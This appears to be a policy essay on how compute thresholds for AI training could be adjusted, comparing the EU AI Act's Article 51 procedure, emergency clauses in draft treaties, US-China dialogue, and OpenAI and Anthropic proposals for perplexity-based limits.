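The European Union already has a FLOP threshold that officials can change without new legislation. Article 51 of its AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer may still build and sell the model but must test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it from theft.

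The same article requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, then have three months to object, and either can extend this period to six. The Parliament can object by a majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720, and the Council by a vote of at least 20 of the 27 governments, together representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect.

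Objections are hard to win because absent members count in favour of the Commission. In July 2022, 278 members of the Parliament voted to block a Commission rule that classed some gas and nuclear projects as green investments, but they needed 353. Either the Parliament or the Council can also take the stronger step of revoking the Commission's power at any time. The power lasts for five years and renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal.

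The Commission had not used its power to change the AI threshold when the duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and it does not seem to have used it since. It has less need to do so than a treaty council would, because it can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model poses no such risk. An AI treaty could copy these exceptions, but officials would then have more to argue about.

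The European procedure gives elected politicians a real chance to stop a change, but it would be slow for a ban. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the computing needed for a given result falls by more than a third in three months and by almost three-fifths in six months. The EU's members had also accepted a common parliament and court long before they shared a FLOP threshold, while countries joining an AI treaty would have neither institution.

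### What a legislature can do in thirty days

Both drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute contain almost the same emergency clause. The director-general may change the FLOP limits at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

Ordinary progress would not justify this power, because even if efficiency improved sixfold a year, the computing needed for a given result would fall by only about 14 percent in thirty days. A sudden discovery might justify it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would be a reason to lower a limit of 10^24 FLOP to about 1.4 × 10^23 before developers could exploit the discovery.

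A legislature can hold a vote within thirty days but can rarely pass a law in that time. Britain's Parliament did replace its asset-freezing rules in two weeks in 2010, but the US Congress took more than six weeks to pass the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, despite overwhelming support. The summer breaks of Congress and the German Bundestag usually last longer than a month, and the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress normally meets every two months.

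The cut would also apply while legislators were still debating it, so each country would need to pass a law in advance giving emergency limits domestic legal force. Legislators would then have thirty days to influence whether the cut continued. In the two-member council, the cut ends unless both governments approve it. The Senate could therefore make its consent to the treaty conditional on a promise that the American member would not extend a cut without a vote in Congress. The same promise would achieve much less in the fifteen-member council, where the United States would have one vote.

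A serious drawback of letting the cut lapse is that, after a discovery like the transformer, either leading state could restore the old limit by doing nothing. Its companies could then train models equivalent to ones that would have needed 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP under the older methods. A treaty could keep the cut in force for another thirty days if a government certified that its legislature had scheduled a vote.

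The clause has other gaps. The director-general could order the same cut again on the thirty-first day, and it is unclear whether a council member can veto an emergency change before the thirty days are over. The clause also covers any change, so it might allow a temporary increase. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s, a common type of AI chip, could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. At that rate, a thousand of them would finish a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP in about six days, so a company could use a temporary increase to build a model that no later vote could undo. The emergency power should therefore cover only reductions.

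### A training run already under way

Suppose a company has completed 3 × 10^23 FLOP of a planned 5 × 10^23 when the director-general cuts the limit from 10^24 to 10^23. The training article in Scher and colleagues' draft does not exempt runs that began legally. A government that discovers a run above the limit must halt it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval.

A pause would not in itself destroy the company's work, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can continue from the latest one. The company could meanwhile use its chips to run existing models, which the draft allows.

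The greater danger is that a temporary cut could permanently end a lawful project. If the council lets the cut lapse after thirty days, the limit returns to 10^24, but the halted run apparently still needs approval, which either council member can veto. The United States and China could therefore use temporary cuts against each other's companies. The treaty could prevent this by letting halted runs restart automatically when an emergency cut lapses.

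It would also need a rule for the unfinished model, which has already used three times the computing that the new limit allows. Inspectors could lock away the saved copies during the emergency. Otherwise the company might release the model, and other developers might train it further.

The technical body can also pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, and the pause lasts until the body considers the runs safe. This power could matter more than the emergency clause, because pausing every run above 10^23 FLOP would have much the same effect as lowering the limit, but without an expiry date. A council member could veto the pause, but a government outside the council could only complain.

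### How the designs compare

| Design | Fastest change | Can the United States or China block it alone? | States outside the deciding body | National approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of the United States and China | At once, for thirty days | Yes, at the latest after thirty days | May advise but not vote | Possible in the two council members |
| Council of fifteen | At once, for thirty days; a vote can follow after 24 hours | No | Help to elect ten members | Hard to fit into 24 hours, and worth only one vote |
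| Network of safety institutes | When an audit finds an unacceptable risk | Depends on the network's rules | Depend on the institutes' judgment | When each country gives its institute legal powers |
| EU threshold | Three months after the Commission adopts the change, unless both institutions clear it sooner | No, neither has a vote | No vote, but their companies must comply to sell in the EU | Through the European Parliament and national ministers |

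The two-member council is the only one of these designs that clearly gives both leading powers the control they usually demand over vital interests, but it is also the worst for the other parties. Letting those parties veto permanent cuts as a group would improve their position without slowing an emergency cut. They would also need a right to challenge an inspector's refusal, because otherwise the United States or China could stop projects by the other parties' companies without changing the limit.

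### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

The dialogue that the United States and China agreed to hold in September 2026 is much more modest than any of these drafts. In the official accounts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also used "artificial intelligence".

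The American name could mislead readers of the draft treaties. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but Trump uses the word for AI in general because he dislikes the usual term. The name is therefore not evidence that either government wants to discuss banning the systems that Scher and colleagues fear.

Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting in November that the two sides would use the dialogue to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could prepare the way for an adjustable limit, because a council must agree on how capable models are before it can agree on how far to lower the limit. The two governments can compare tests without either of them accepting a limit.

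In Shenzhen, Xi called on the United States and China to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Those disputes would complicate a shared limit, since China could reasonably ask why it should accept a cap on training while the United States also restricted its supply of chips.

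### Limits agreed among companies

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). This approach would not start with a treaty. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

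OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a typical probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a lower score is better. A training method that improved prediction would also lower the score, so a limit on perplexity would not need regular cuts to offset better methods. Developers can also forecast perplexity from smaller training runs more reliably than they can forecast particular abilities.

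Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected the measure to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. That is a strong objection, because such training can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could stay within the limit while building the kind of system the limit was meant to delay.

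Companies could change a limit among themselves faster than governments could, and no parliament would have to ratify the change. But voters would have even less control than they have over a treaty council, and a company that stood to gain from a higher limit would help set it. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may also break competition law unless governments give them permission. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would not bind a Chinese laboratory or an American rival that refused to join, so governments would still have to turn the limit into law.
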